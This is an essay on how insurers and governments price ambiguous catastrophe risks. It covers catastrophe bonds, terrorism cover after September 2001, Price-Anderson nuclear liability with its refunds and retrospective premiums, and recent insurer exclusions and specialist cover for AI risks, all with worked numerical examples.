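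A defender of ambiguity aversion could reply that a bad enough hurricane makes reinsurers doubt every catastrophe model, including those for earthquakes. In Froot and O'Connell's test, the resulting price increase would look like the effect of a capital shortage. But this reply explains the later price falls less well. The multiple on the Successor bond dropped from 3.5 to 2.8 in one year, and reinsurance prices in 1998 were about half their level after Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California. A year or two without a disaster is very little evidence about a 1-in-100-year event, so reinsurers had hardly any more reason to trust their models.

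Differences between perils also count against ambiguity as the main cause. Lane and Mahul found much higher multiples for American windstorms than for Japanese ones, although American hurricanes are among the most studied catastrophes and should carry a relatively small ambiguity load. American windstorms made up 44% of the expected losses in the bond market, and Japanese windstorms only 4%. Investors who already held a lot of American hurricane risk would want more money to add to it than to cover a Japanese storm, which would probably strike in a different year.

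In a companion paper, *On The Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, Froot and O'Connell (2008) found that reinsurers' market power could not fully explain the high prices and that their cost of capital appeared to play an important part. Any permanent ambiguity load can be no larger than prices in the cheapest years allow. Some hurricane cover in 2005 sold for no more than the modelled expected loss, which left no room for any load unless the sellers believed the models overstated losses.

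### Why investors might stay away

Capital could be scarce partly because investors dislike ambiguity. In *A Cat Bond Premium Puzzle?* (2000), Bantwal and Kunreuther tried to explain why investment managers were reluctant to buy catastrophe bonds that paid considerably more than speculative company debt with similar risk. Ambiguity aversion was one of their explanations, and the others were also behavioural. Investors may feel losses more keenly than gains and check their results too often, so a bond that is attractive over ten years looks frightening over one. They may worry about a disaster out of proportion to its probability. Managers also have to spend time learning how the bonds work, which isn't worthwhile for a small holding.

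Most of these explanations predict a high premium. They differ more in how the premium would change over time. The cost of learning about the bonds should fall as more managers come to know them, while experts could go on disagreeing about hurricanes for decades. But capital also becomes less scarce as the market grows, so a fall in prices would not show which explanation was right.

### Froot and Posner's two bonds

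Froot and Posner (2002), in *The Pricing of Event Risks with Parameter Uncertainty*, calculated that a rational investor would charge almost nothing extra for not knowing the true probabilities. Practitioners had often cited this uncertainty as the reason investors demanded high spreads.

Suppose a bond pays a spread s above the risk-free interest rate. With probability P, a catastrophe occurs and the investor loses the whole principal. The average return above the risk-free rate is s − P. If P is 1% and s is 4%, which were realistic values for such bonds at the time, the investor earns an average of 3% a year for taking the risk.

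If the modellers' estimate is uncertain but right on average, the uncertainty does not change the required spread. Only the average probability matters, as with a single insurance policy, and this holds however much of the bond the investor owns.

With two bonds, as with many warranties, shared uncertainty can make losses correlated. Suppose one bond covers a hurricane and the other an independent earthquake, but the same flawed method produced both estimates. Froot and Posner write u for the correlation between the two modelling errors and σ for the standard deviation of each true probability around its average. The correlation between losses on the two bonds is then:

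correlation = u × σ² ÷ [P × (1 − P)]

With P and σ both 1% and errors that always occur together (u = 1), the correlation is 0.0001 ÷ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The last step converts the correlation into a price. The investor already owns the first bond and will buy an equal amount of the second only if this does not lower the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, its average excess return divided by its standard deviation. For equal holdings, the lowest acceptable spread on the second bond is:

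s₂ = P + (s₁ − P) × (√(2 + 2 × correlation) − 1)

The spread must be at least 2.24% if the correlation is zero and at least 2.26% if it is 1%. Uncertainty about the probabilities therefore adds only two basis points (0.02 percentage points) to the minimum spread, although this price was meant to show the effect of that uncertainty.

Modelling uncertainty can even lower the required spread. Two bonds on neighbouring parts of Florida will often lose money in the same storm, but if the modelling errors for the two areas are only loosely related, the uncertainty makes joint losses a little less common. With a correlation of 50% between the events and 50% between the errors, the required spread falls by 11 basis points. Froot and Posner found a large increase, of up to 214 basis points, when a loss on one bond makes a loss on the other less likely. Such bonds hedge each other, and uncertainty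 makes the hedge less reliable, but few pairs of catastrophe bonds are related in this way.

### How far the result extends

Shared modelling errors have a larger effect on a specialist fund than on a portfolio of two bonds. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 100 bonds on independent perils, each with a 1% chance of loss, and wants the Sharpe ratio of about 0.30 that Froot and Posner's first bond offers. If the probabilities are known, diversification removes most of the risk and the fund needs a spread of 1.30%. If all the modelling errors occur together, it needs 1.42%. As the number of bonds grows, the extra spread needed for shared errors rises from 12 basis points towards 30. That limit is 15 times Froot and Posner's figure, but only a tenth of the 300 basis points that investors earned above the expected loss.

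Wider disagreement would have a larger effect. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the true probability is 10%, and otherwise it is zero. The average is still 1%, but σ is now 3%, and the highest possible extra spread for the fund is 90 basis points. So a rational investor might charge a noticeable ambiguity load if estimates differed by orders of magnitude and the errors affected the whole portfolio.

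Froot and Posner also assume that the models are right on average. They admit that investors might disagree, but think it unlikely that anyone's intuition is more accurate than a sophisticated simulation. But investors can suspect that the models leave something out without knowing better than the modellers. An investor who sees a 10% chance that the true probability is 10%, and otherwise accepts the modelled 1%, has an average probability of 1.9%. This would justify 90 basis points of extra spread as expected loss, with no ambiguity load. To justify the whole 4% in this way, the investor would have to give the higher figure a one-in-three chance.

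Froot and Posner show that the observed spreads are not a rational response to moderate uncertainty about probabilities. Their model assumes an investor who is neutral towards ambiguity, so it does not count against Bantwal and Kunreuther's explanation. An investor who dislikes such uncertainty might still demand those spreads. The model also does not apply directly to a reinsurer with a survival constraint, which needs extra capital if it takes its most pessimistic model seriously. A catastrophe bond investor has no such constraint, because the collateral account already holds the full amount of the cover. But Froot and Posner thought that reinsurers were setting the price for everyone. If so, a reinsurer's ambiguity load could end up in the price of a bond whose buyers do not need one.

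### The winner's curse

The winner's curse, which Hogarth and Kunreuther discussed, can justify a large load. Suppose the expected loss on a policy is $1,000, and each insurer makes its own estimate, which is equally likely to be $800, $1,000 or $1,200. The estimates are right on average, but the customer takes the lowest quote.

When two insurers each quote their own estimate, the lower quote averages $911. With five insurers, at least one estimates $800 about 87% of the time, and the winning quote averages $827. The winner loses an average of $173 per policy, even though no insurer's estimate is biased. To break even, all five have to multiply their estimates by about 1.21. This 21% load increases with the number of bidders and the inaccuracy of their estimates, and insurers would need it even if they did not dislike ambiguity.

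The problem is worse for an insurer whose rivals have better information. In *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024) compared data on the wildfire risk of individual properties with the pricing methods that home insurers filed with regulators. Firms that used simpler methods charged relatively high prices in high-risk areas or did not sell there. Boomhower and colleagues interpreted this pattern using a theoretical model in which insurers differ in how finely they can sort homes by risk, and regulation limits what they can do.

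Suppose half the homes in a town have an expected loss of $500 and the other half $1,500. Insurer A can tell them apart, but insurer B cannot. If B charges its average estimate of $1,000, A will undercut it on every lower-risk home, and B will collect $1,000 each for homes that cost it $1,500 on average. As Fowlie says in LAist's *There's another reason for high home insurance rates*, "The winner's curse here is the homes I'm winning". B therefore has to charge $1,500 or leave the town.

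To an outsider who knows only B's estimate, the $1,500 price appears to include a 50% ambiguity load. B charges $1,500 because that is its expected loss on the customers who would accept its offer. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in market data, but the difference matters because a load of this second kind would disappear if B could buy A's information or if A were not in the market.

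A public insurer that covers every customer in a market has no rival to undercut it. In the first example, a single insurer's estimates average $1,000, so it breaks even without a load. In the second, it insures both halves of the town, so $1,000 is the right average price. This advantage depends on customers being unable to leave. If cover is voluntary, the owners of safe homes may decide that $1,000 is too much and go without. If private insurers can compete for these owners, the public insurer is in the same position as insurer B.

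Competition on information probably matters less for catastrophe bonds, because every investor receives the same risk analysis. It could matter a good deal for terrorism cover, where an insurer may suspect that a building's owner or a government agency has information the insurer lacks.

### Airports after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers included terrorism in ordinary policies at little or no extra charge. Afterwards they withdrew this cover from airports across the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JWA insurance costs jump more than 60%*. In the best-known case, Knorr told a Senate committee that Chicago had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of war and terrorism liability cover at O'Hare and Midway airports (*Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*, 2001). The insurer cancelled the policy, and a replacement would cost $6.95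 million for $150 million of cover.

Dividing premium by cover gives a rate of 0.017% before the attacks and 4.63% afterwards, an increase of about 278 times. (Knorr gave a slightly larger figure because he rounded the old rate down to 16 cents per $1,000.) This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the smaller policy presumably covered the first $150 million of a loss, the part an attack is most likely to reach. That part must have accounted for between a fifth of the old premium ($25,000) and all of it ($125,000), so the price of the same cover rose by between 56 and 278 times.

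Other quotes from the period were much lower. Williams (2001) reported that an airport obtained $50 million of war and terrorism cover for $303,000 and was considering another $100 million for $572,950. The San Diego Tribune (2002) reported that San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge could buy $90 million of terrorism cover for $550,000.

| Cover | Limit | Annual premium | Rate | Break-even frequency of a total loss |
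|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Hare and Midway, before the attacks | $750 million | $125,000 | 0.017% | 1 in 6,000 years |
| O'Hare and Midway, renewal quote | $150 million | $6.95 million | 4.63% | 1 in 22 years |
| Williams's airport, cover obtained | $50 million | $303,000 | 0.61% | 1 in 165 years |
| Williams's airport, further offer | $100 million | $572,950 | 0.57% | 1 in 175 years |
| Golden Gate Bridge, 2002 | $90 million | $550,000 | 0.61% | 1 in 164 years |

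Chicago's quote for $150 million of cover was about eight times the price of the same cover at Williams's airport. Some difference makes sense, because O'Hare was a more obvious target and Chicago was insuring two airports. The other three rates are oddly close together for such different risks. Underwriters may have charged a going rate of about 0.6% because they could not estimate the probability of a loss at each site.

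Ambiguity probably contributed to these prices, but so did at least two other factors. First, insurers had raised their estimates of the probability of an attack, with good reason. Suppose an underwriter in early 2001 thought that attacks on this scale happened either once in 20 years or once in 1,000 years, and gave the higher frequency a 1% chance. The average annual probability would be 0.15%. After one attack, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the higher frequency to 34% and the average probability to 1.74%. Expected loss rises twelvefold without any ambiguity load, and an underwriter who had been more confident beforehand could justify a larger increase.

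Insurers were also short of capital. Miami Today quoted a broker who said that aviation insurers withdrew their war-risk cover, then offered smaller amounts for 25% of the cost of the main liability policy, up from 10%. The newspaper said the increase was meant to replenish the insurers' funds. Prices also rose for cover that excluded terrorism. The Golden Gate Bridge's insurance doubled in price to $1.1 million even though it no longer covered terrorism, and its liability cover fell from $125 million to $50 million. Chicago's airports expected premiums for their other property and liability insurance to double, triple or quadruple.

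Several of these figures are offers that nobody had accepted. The bridge's managers declined theirs, which also required them to buy $10 million of property cover for $1.2 million. An insurer may quote a price that high as a way of declining to sell, as the actuary did with "near 100 cents to the dollar" for the computer warranty. Such a quote does not show what price a willing buyer and seller would have agreed on.

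### The federal backstop

Knorr asked Congress to make the federal government an insurer against future attacks. Others doubted the need for it. In Fox News' *Insurance Industry Fine After 9/11*, the Consumer Federation of America argued in 2002 that insurers were doing well and, with contributions from their policyholders, could afford to repay any federal help. A Republican Senate aide thought there was evidence that the industry had worked out how to assess the risk.

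Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It required commercial property and liability insurers to offer their customers terrorism cover, and the government promised to pay most of the claims from a large foreign attack. Each insurer would first pay a deductible, set for 2003 at 7% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government would then pay 90% of the rest, up to a limit of $100 billion for the whole industry. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $500 million of claims would pay the first $70 million and 10% of the remaining $430 million, for a total of $113 million, and the government would pay the other $387 million.

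The government charged insurers nothing in advance for this promise. After an attack, it could recover some of its payments through a surcharge on commercial policies. Congress has renewed the programme several times on less generous terms. The latest renewal, in 2019, runs to the end of 2027.

Private terrorism premiums fell in the years after the Act, and no attack of similar size took place. The fall in premiums is not enough to show that insurers' ambiguity load shrank. Quiet years are weak evidence of lower risk, and after ten years without an attack, the underwriter in the earlier example should lower the average probability only from 1.74% to 1.25%, a fall of 28%. Capital also returned to the industry over this period, and the Act had removed the largest losses from insurers' books without charge. In the example above, the insurer keeps less than a quarter of the claims, so its price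 should be much lower even if its view of terrorism is the same as in 2001.

The federal price of zero is below any estimate of the expected loss, so it contains no ambiguity load or capital load. Any surcharge after an attack would fall on commercial policyholders generally, including businesses that had never bought terrorism cover.

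## Nuclear liability: premiums set before any losses

Congress supplemented private insurance for nuclear accidents before it did so for terrorism. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divided the cost of reactor accidents between insurance companies and the government. Commercial nuclear power had no accident record, so insurers and the government had to set prices without loss data. Insurers later refunded premiums that turned out to be too high, and from the 1970s Congress made operators pay for the largest losses after an accident instead of before.

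### Rates set by judgment

Utilities planning reactors in the mid-1950s wanted liability cover of $50 million or more. No insurer could offer that much alone, so insurers formed pools in which each member took a fixed share of every policy. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* describes the pools' first eleven years. The two pools that sold liability insurance could cover $60 million per reactor at first and $74 million from 1966. Insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from nearly all their other policies, so each company knew the most it could lose, however wrong the probability estimates were.

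The pools' only evidence was the good safety record of the government's own reactors. Committees of underwriters, helped by nuclear engineers, chose a premium for the first $1 million of cover at a typical power reactor. They adjusted it for the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment, then charged less for each further layer of cover. The table uses McClure's example of a reactor whose first $1 million of cover costs $50,000. The last column shows how often accidents would have to use up the whole layer for claims to equal premiums, ignoring expenses.

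| Layer of cover | Premium per $1 million | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $50,000 | 1 in 20 years |
| Next $4 million | $25,000 | 1 in 40 years |
| Next $5 million | $10,000 | 1 in 100 years |
| Next $10 million | $5,000 | 1 in 200 years |
| Next $20 million | $2,500 | 1 in 400 years |
| Next $20 million | $1,250 | 1 in 800 years |
| Last $14 million | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 years |

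The full $74 million of coverage cost $339,000 a year. The committees had no data on how much rarer large accidents were than small ones, and the round percentages suggest they guessed.

In the top layer, the price depended little on the probability of a loss. The pools would not insure a power reactor for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, and McClure explains that companies needed a meaningful return on such high limits even if the hazard was practically non-existent. This is a capital load, much like the fixed 3.2% in catastrophe bond prices. For safer facilities, the minimum premium for the full $74 million was $18,750. That is 0.025% of the cover, a tenth of the lowest bank fee he mentions for keeping a loan available. McClure misplaced the decimal point, giving 0.253%, and so described the premium as similar to the bank fees.

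After eleven years, the pools still did not know whether their premiums were too high or too low. Half a century later, underwriters' judgment was still the main factor in the rates, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2019, sites with one reactor paid an average of $987,000 for $450 million of cover.

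### The government's fee

The pools' $60 million was far less than a serious accident might cost. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Experts' estimates of the annual probability of a major radiation release ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion for each large reactor. If a release caused $7 billion in damage, the expected property damage would therefore be between $7 and $70,000 per reactor each year.

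Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government promised to pay up to $500 million above the private insurance. The Act also capped total liability at $560 million, so victims could not have claimed for damage beyond that. In return, operators paid an indemnity fee of $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. Thermal capacity is the heat a reactor produces, roughly three times its electrical output. The operator of a reactor with 3 million kilowatts of thermal capacity would pay $90,000 a year, or $180 per million dollars of cover, less than a fifth of the pools' price for their top layer.

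McClure calls the fee very small and the indemnity in effect a subsidy. The fee was low compared with private prices, but it was not necessarily below the expected loss. At $180 per million, the government would break even if an accident at a large reactor used up the whole $500 million once in 5,600 years. With the most pessimistic probability from the 1957 study, 1 in 100,000, the expected payout from a major accident was only $5,000 a year. Smaller accidents would add an unknown amount to this.

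The Act's purpose explains the fee better than any estimate of risk does. The economist Anthony Heyes wrote in Regulation (2002) that Congress intended the Act as short-term protection for an infant industry and expected it to last ten years. A fee based only on capacity was easy to calculate and small enough not to discourage investors. At the full rate, the seven power reactors that the pools insured at the end of 1966 would together have owed about $47,000 a year.

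As private cover grew, the government's share shrank, and the fee fell with it. Under the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the scheme, the fee was $24 per thousand kilowatts for an indemnity of $300 million to $399 million, and it fell by $6 with each $100 million reduction in the indemnity until it reached $6. Private insurers were replacing the lowest part of the government's layer, which an accident was most likely to reach, so a fee based on expected loss would have fallen faster at first.

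### Refunding unused premiums

The pools could not tell whether they were overcharging, so they agreed to give back premiums they did not need. Under their Industry Credit Rating Plan, they put about 70% of each liability premium (later about 75%) into a reserve fund that could pay only for claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years they refunded what was left. The insurers used the rest of each premium for expenses, commissions, taxes and profit.

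McClure works through the refund of 1958 premiums. Operators and other customers had paid $357,465 that year, and $243,480 of that went into the reserve. The $243,480 was 2.04% of all the reserve premiums from 1958 to 1967, so the 1958 customers received 2.04% of the fund. The fund held $11.8 million, because claims since 1957 had totaled only $112,378. The refund was $241,209, or 99% of the reserve premium. A claim against one reactor would have reduced everyone's refund by the same percentage.

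Refunds were smaller after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. Quattrocchi (1981) reported in *Refund of Reserve Premium for 1970* that customers got back about $850,000, or 28% of what they had paid into the reserve. The figures for 1989 onwards come from Arceneaux and colleagues.

| Year of premium | Share of reserve refunded | Share of whole premium refunded |
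|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 99% | 67% |
| 1970 | 28% | about 20% |
| 1989 | 21% | 16% |
| 2008 | 92% | 70% |
| All years, 1957 to 2008 | 62% | 47% |

In total, insurers refunded $782 million, nearly half of all the premiums they had collected over those years.

The credit plan lets an insurer charge for ambiguity and return the money if claims turn out to be low. Suppose an optimist expects $200,000 of claims over ten years and a pessimist expects $700,000. An ordinary insurer that collects $700,000 makes an extra $500,000 if the optimist is right. Under the credit plan, the insurer returns that $500,000 to its customers. The customers and the insurer therefore don't have to settle their disagreement at the start, and the insurer has less reason to exaggerate it.

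Customers still lose the interest, because insurers keep the investment income on the reserve. Arceneaux and colleagues report that this income makes up about half of what insurers earn from these risks. Suppose an operator pays $100, of which $75 goes into the reserve, and gets back $69 ten years later. At 5% interest, that refund is worth $42 on the day the operator pays the premium, so the insurance costs $58 in present value, compared with $31 if interest is ignored. McClure notes that the larger utilities disliked having so much money tied up for ten years.

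Ten years is also too short to show that insurers overestimated the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the industry should expect one $74 million accident a century. The expected loss is then $740,000 a year, which customers pay into the reserve. If the pools refund each year's payment after ten years without an accident, the fund never holds more than $7.4 million. The refunds return most of the expected loss as well as any ambiguity load. When the accident comes, the members would have to cover the other $66.6 million from the part of the premium they keep and the interest on the reserve, because the plan does not allow them to recover it through a surcharge.

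The plan works better for smaller, more frequent claims, which have made up most of the pools' costs. Insurers paid about $522 million in claims and expenses up to 2018, of which only $71 million was for Three Mile Island. Most claims came from workers and members of the public who blamed routine operations for injuries or damage.

### Charging after an accident

In December 1975 President Ford's adviser James Cannon sent him a bill to phase out the government indemnity (summarised in Cannon 1975, *H.R. 8631*). Private operators would instead promise to share any accident costs above the insurance on the reactor involved. These promised payments, called retrospective premiums, became part of a master policy that took effect in August 1977 (eCFR, *§ 140.109 Appendix I*).

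When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the insurance and the operators' promises to pay together passed $560 million, and the government's indemnity for large reactors ended. By 2020 each of the 94 reactors in the scheme could owe up to $137.6 million per accident, including a 5% surcharge if the basic amount was not enough. Together with $450 million of ordinary insurance, this made $13.4 billion available. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the limits are now $500 million for the insurance and about $158 million per reactor for the retrospective premium. Operators may pay the premium in instalments of no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

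Operators pay retrospective premiums only after an accident, so nobody has to estimate a probability in advance. Suppose each accident is severe enough to require the full $137.6 million from all 94 reactors. If such accidents happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, each reactor's expected bill is about $1.3 million a year. If they happen once in a million, it is about $13,000. An insurer selling this cover would have to choose a figure between the two and would probably add an ambiguity load.

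The operators still bear the ambiguity and may have to hold money or arrange credit in case they are charged. They also pay the same amount whether the accident was at their own reactor or someone else's, which weakens the incentive to prevent one. But the cost falls on the industry that creates the risk, unlike the surcharge that Congress later allowed after terrorist attacks.

The amount available depends on the number of operators and their ability to pay. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020. An industry with a few firms, such as advanced AI, could spread the cost much less widely. If some operators default after an accident, the pool advances up to $30 million. In 2019 it charged each reactor a flat $30,000 for administration and this guarantee, which covers the risk of default rather than the risk of an accident. Operators pay nothing else in advance for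 the second layer.

No American accident has required retrospective premiums. The $71 million paid for Three Mile Island was well below the private insurance available, which was $140 million according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and $160 million according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, about 15 times what the American scheme could pay in 2020. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if an accident exceeds the limit, and charges nothing for this.

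### Two subsidies from one premium

Economists have tried to calculate what operators would pay if they had to insure against these larger losses too. The difference between that price and what they pay is the implied subsidy from the cap on liability.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy created by the liability cap from two figures, the premium for the first $160 million of private cover and an official estimate of the worst case. Heyes and Liston-Heyes later gave that worst case as an annual chance of 8 in 10 million that a reactor would cause at least $10 billion of damage. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that a log-logistic curve related the size of an accident to its probability, and chose the curve that best fitted both figures. They calculated the uninsured losses from the part of the curve above the cap.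 They estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982, and $21 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

In their comment *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that these figures were four to ten times too high, and estimated $13.3 million and $2.3 million instead. They used the same method and premium but read the insurance contract differently. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed it covered only accidents with total damage below $160 million, but it paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident.

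Suppose insurers expect to pay $280,000 a year per reactor, accidents cost either $100 million or $1 billion, and the larger kind is half as frequent. Under the correct reading, insurers pay $100 million for a small accident and $160 million for a large one. An expected payment of $280,000 a year then implies one small accident in 643 years and one large accident in 1,286. Under the mistaken reading, insurers pay nothing for a large accident, so small accidents alone must account for the $280,000. This implies one small accident in 357 years and one large accident in 714. The expected cost above $560 million rises from $342,000 to $616,000 a year, although the premium has not changed.

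In *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied the method to a Canadian reactor with a premium of C$125,000 and a liability cap of C$75 million. Published estimates of the annual chance of the most severe accident ranged from about 1 in 1.2 million to more than 1 in 100,000, and estimates of the damage ranged from C$1 billion to C$100 billion. Heyes and Liston-Heyes tried ten combinations within roughly these ranges, keeping the premium the same. The implied subsidy ran from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year, about a 300-fold range.

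These subsidy estimates are hard to reconcile with the assumed accident probabilities. When the worst case was C$10 billion, raising its probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 a year increased the subsidy only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million. The C$14.7 million subsidy implies uninsured losses of C$10.3 million a year. But the premium, after a deduction for overheads, implies that an accident above C$75 million happens at most once in 857 years. To produce those losses, such accidents would have to cost almost C$9 billion on average, which is close to the worst case that was supposed to happen once in a million years.

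The fitting rule may be responsible. Heyes and Liston-Heyes calculated the ratio between the curve's value and each of the two figures, then chose a curve that made the product of the ratios close to one. They believed this would bring both ratios close to one, but a curve 1,000 times too high on one figure and 1,000 times too low on the other also satisfies the rule. They took the rule from Dubin and Rothwell, whose American estimates may have the same fault.

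Heyes raised a different objection to both American estimates in *Regulation*, where he called them unreliable at best. The method depends on the insurer knowing the true probabilities and setting the premium accordingly. He thought insurers were as ignorant as everyone else, a condition he called "symmetric ignorance", and that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

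The way the pools set their rates supports him. An underwriter who expects to refund any excess can set the premium well above the expected loss. If half the premium is a load for capital and ambiguity, a method that treats the whole premium as expected loss will estimate accidents to be about twice as frequent as the underwriter believes. When the economist extrapolates from that estimate to losses a hundred times larger, the load will be reported as a subsidy.

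### Learning from years without a loss

Operating experience should gradually narrow such disagreements. Suppose accidents happen at a constant rate λ per reactor-year, and an expert's best average estimate of λ is 1/b. If the expert's uncertainty follows an exponential curve, the weight on each possible rate is proportional to e^(−bλ). The chance of T reactor-years without an accident is e^(−λT). Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give e^(−(b+T)λ), which is the same curve with b + T in place of b. The new estimate is therefore

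rate after T loss-free years = 1/(b + T)

After 5,000 loss-free reactor-years, a pessimist who first put the chance of a loss at 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year lowers it to 1 in 6,000, while an optimist who started at 1 in 100,000 moves only to 1 in 105,000. The gap between their estimates shrinks from 100-fold to 17.5-fold.

An insurer that began by weighting the pessimist and the optimist equally should also change the weights. So long a run without an accident had only a 17% chance (1,000 ÷ 6,000) under the pessimist's beliefs and a 95% chance under the optimist's, so the weight on the pessimist falls from 50% to 15%.

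| Loss-free reactor-years | Pessimist | Optimist | Ratio | Weight on pessimist | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% | 1 in 1,980 |
| 500 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 100,500 | 67 | 40% | 1 in 3,660 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 17.5 | 15% | 1 in 30,400 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 2.9 | 3% | 1 in 142,000 |

After 5,000 reactor-years without a loss, the expected loss is about a fifteenth of its initial value. An insurer that kept its original premium would by then be charging a very large load, even if it had started with none.

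A single accident just after the 5,000th year would undo much of this. Both experts would double their estimates, and the weight on the pessimist would increase from 15% to 75%. The weighted average would rise nearly eightfold, to about 1 in 3,900.

More confident experts would revise their estimates more slowly. If each expert held the starting estimate as firmly as if it were based on ten observed accidents instead of one, 5,000 years without an accident would lower the pessimist's estimate only to 1 in 1,500, and the two estimates would still differ by a factor of 67.

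The calculation also assumes that the hazard is constant and the same for every reactor. With 94 reactors, 5,000 reactor-years take 53 years, during which equipment ages, regulators tighten the rules and engineers introduce new designs. The earlier years overstate today's risk if changes such as those American regulators required after Fukushima made reactors safer, but understate it if ageing has made accidents more likely. For a completely new design, an insurer may be justified in counting only a few of the loss-free years from older reactors, which would leave the experts' estimates nearly as far apart as they were at the start.

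## Private insurance for AI risks since 2025

Since 2025, many American insurers have sought permission to exclude AI risks from standard business policies, much as insurers excluded nuclear accidents in the 1950s. A few sell separate AI cover in small amounts. An insurer facing an ambiguous new risk can charge a load, cap what it will pay, exclude the risk from a broader policy, or refuse the customer. For AI, insurers have mostly used caps and exclusions, because a higher price does little to protect them if one faulty model causes losses at thousands of clients at once.

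### Removing AI from standard policies

Insurers wrote most business policies without AI in mind. A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages property or defames a rival, and without an exclusion it will usually pay if a chatbot caused the harm. The industry calls this "silent" cover. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re found that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS. The insurers were in effect charging nothing for these risks, much as insurers had charged little or nothing for terrorism before September 2001.

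The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wordings that most American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley had already drafted a broader one. Insurance Journal (2026) describes all four.

| Exclusion | Type of policy | Losses no longer covered |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
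| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors, fiduciary liability | Any claim based on the use or development of AI |

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer dangerous instructions that lead to an injury, and also accuses a rival shop of fraud. Under CG 40 47 the insurer pays neither claim, while under CG 40 48 it pays only for the injury. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so CSIS points out that an insurer could try to invoke it even when a plaintiff only alleges that AI was involved.

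State regulators have approved most of the requests. The usual figure, more than 80%, comes from a 23 April 2026 article in The Information, a technology news site. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* repeats the figure, attributes the requests to Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and lists Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states with the most approvals. CSIS refers in one place to requests from subsidiaries of large insurers and in another to insurers' requests in general. The narrower description seems safer. An insurer may also file the same exclusion in many states, so the figure is not the share of insurers or policies affected.

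CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and lists AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax among those seeking them. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

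Reports from the autumn are no more precise. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company hopes to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risks. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warns that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Kenneally and Doyle both have a commercial interest in insurers continuing to offer cover.

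Insurers may also use exclusions to start charging for AI risks that they had been covering for nothing, by removing the cover and then offering it back for an extra premium. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may do this, partly because broad exclusions would make their policies harder to sell.

### Policies that cover AI

Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), the leading ones now add wording to confirm that a security failure caused by AI still counts as one. Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re (under the name aiSure) also sell cover for specific faults in AI models, such as poor performance, invented answers or copyright infringement. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June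 2026.

CSIS reports that limits for these specialist products reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. Limits for AI claims within a cyber policy can be much lower. For example, Infosecurity Magazine describes a $5 million programme that might pay $500,000 for an AI claim.

Underwriters with few past claims to study have to examine the customer instead. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that the premium should depend heavily on how much the system can do without human approval. A supervised drafting assistant would then cost less to insure than an agent that can make payments. Such assessments help underwriters rank customers by risk, but setting premiums also requires a base rate, and there are few claims from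 which to calculate one.

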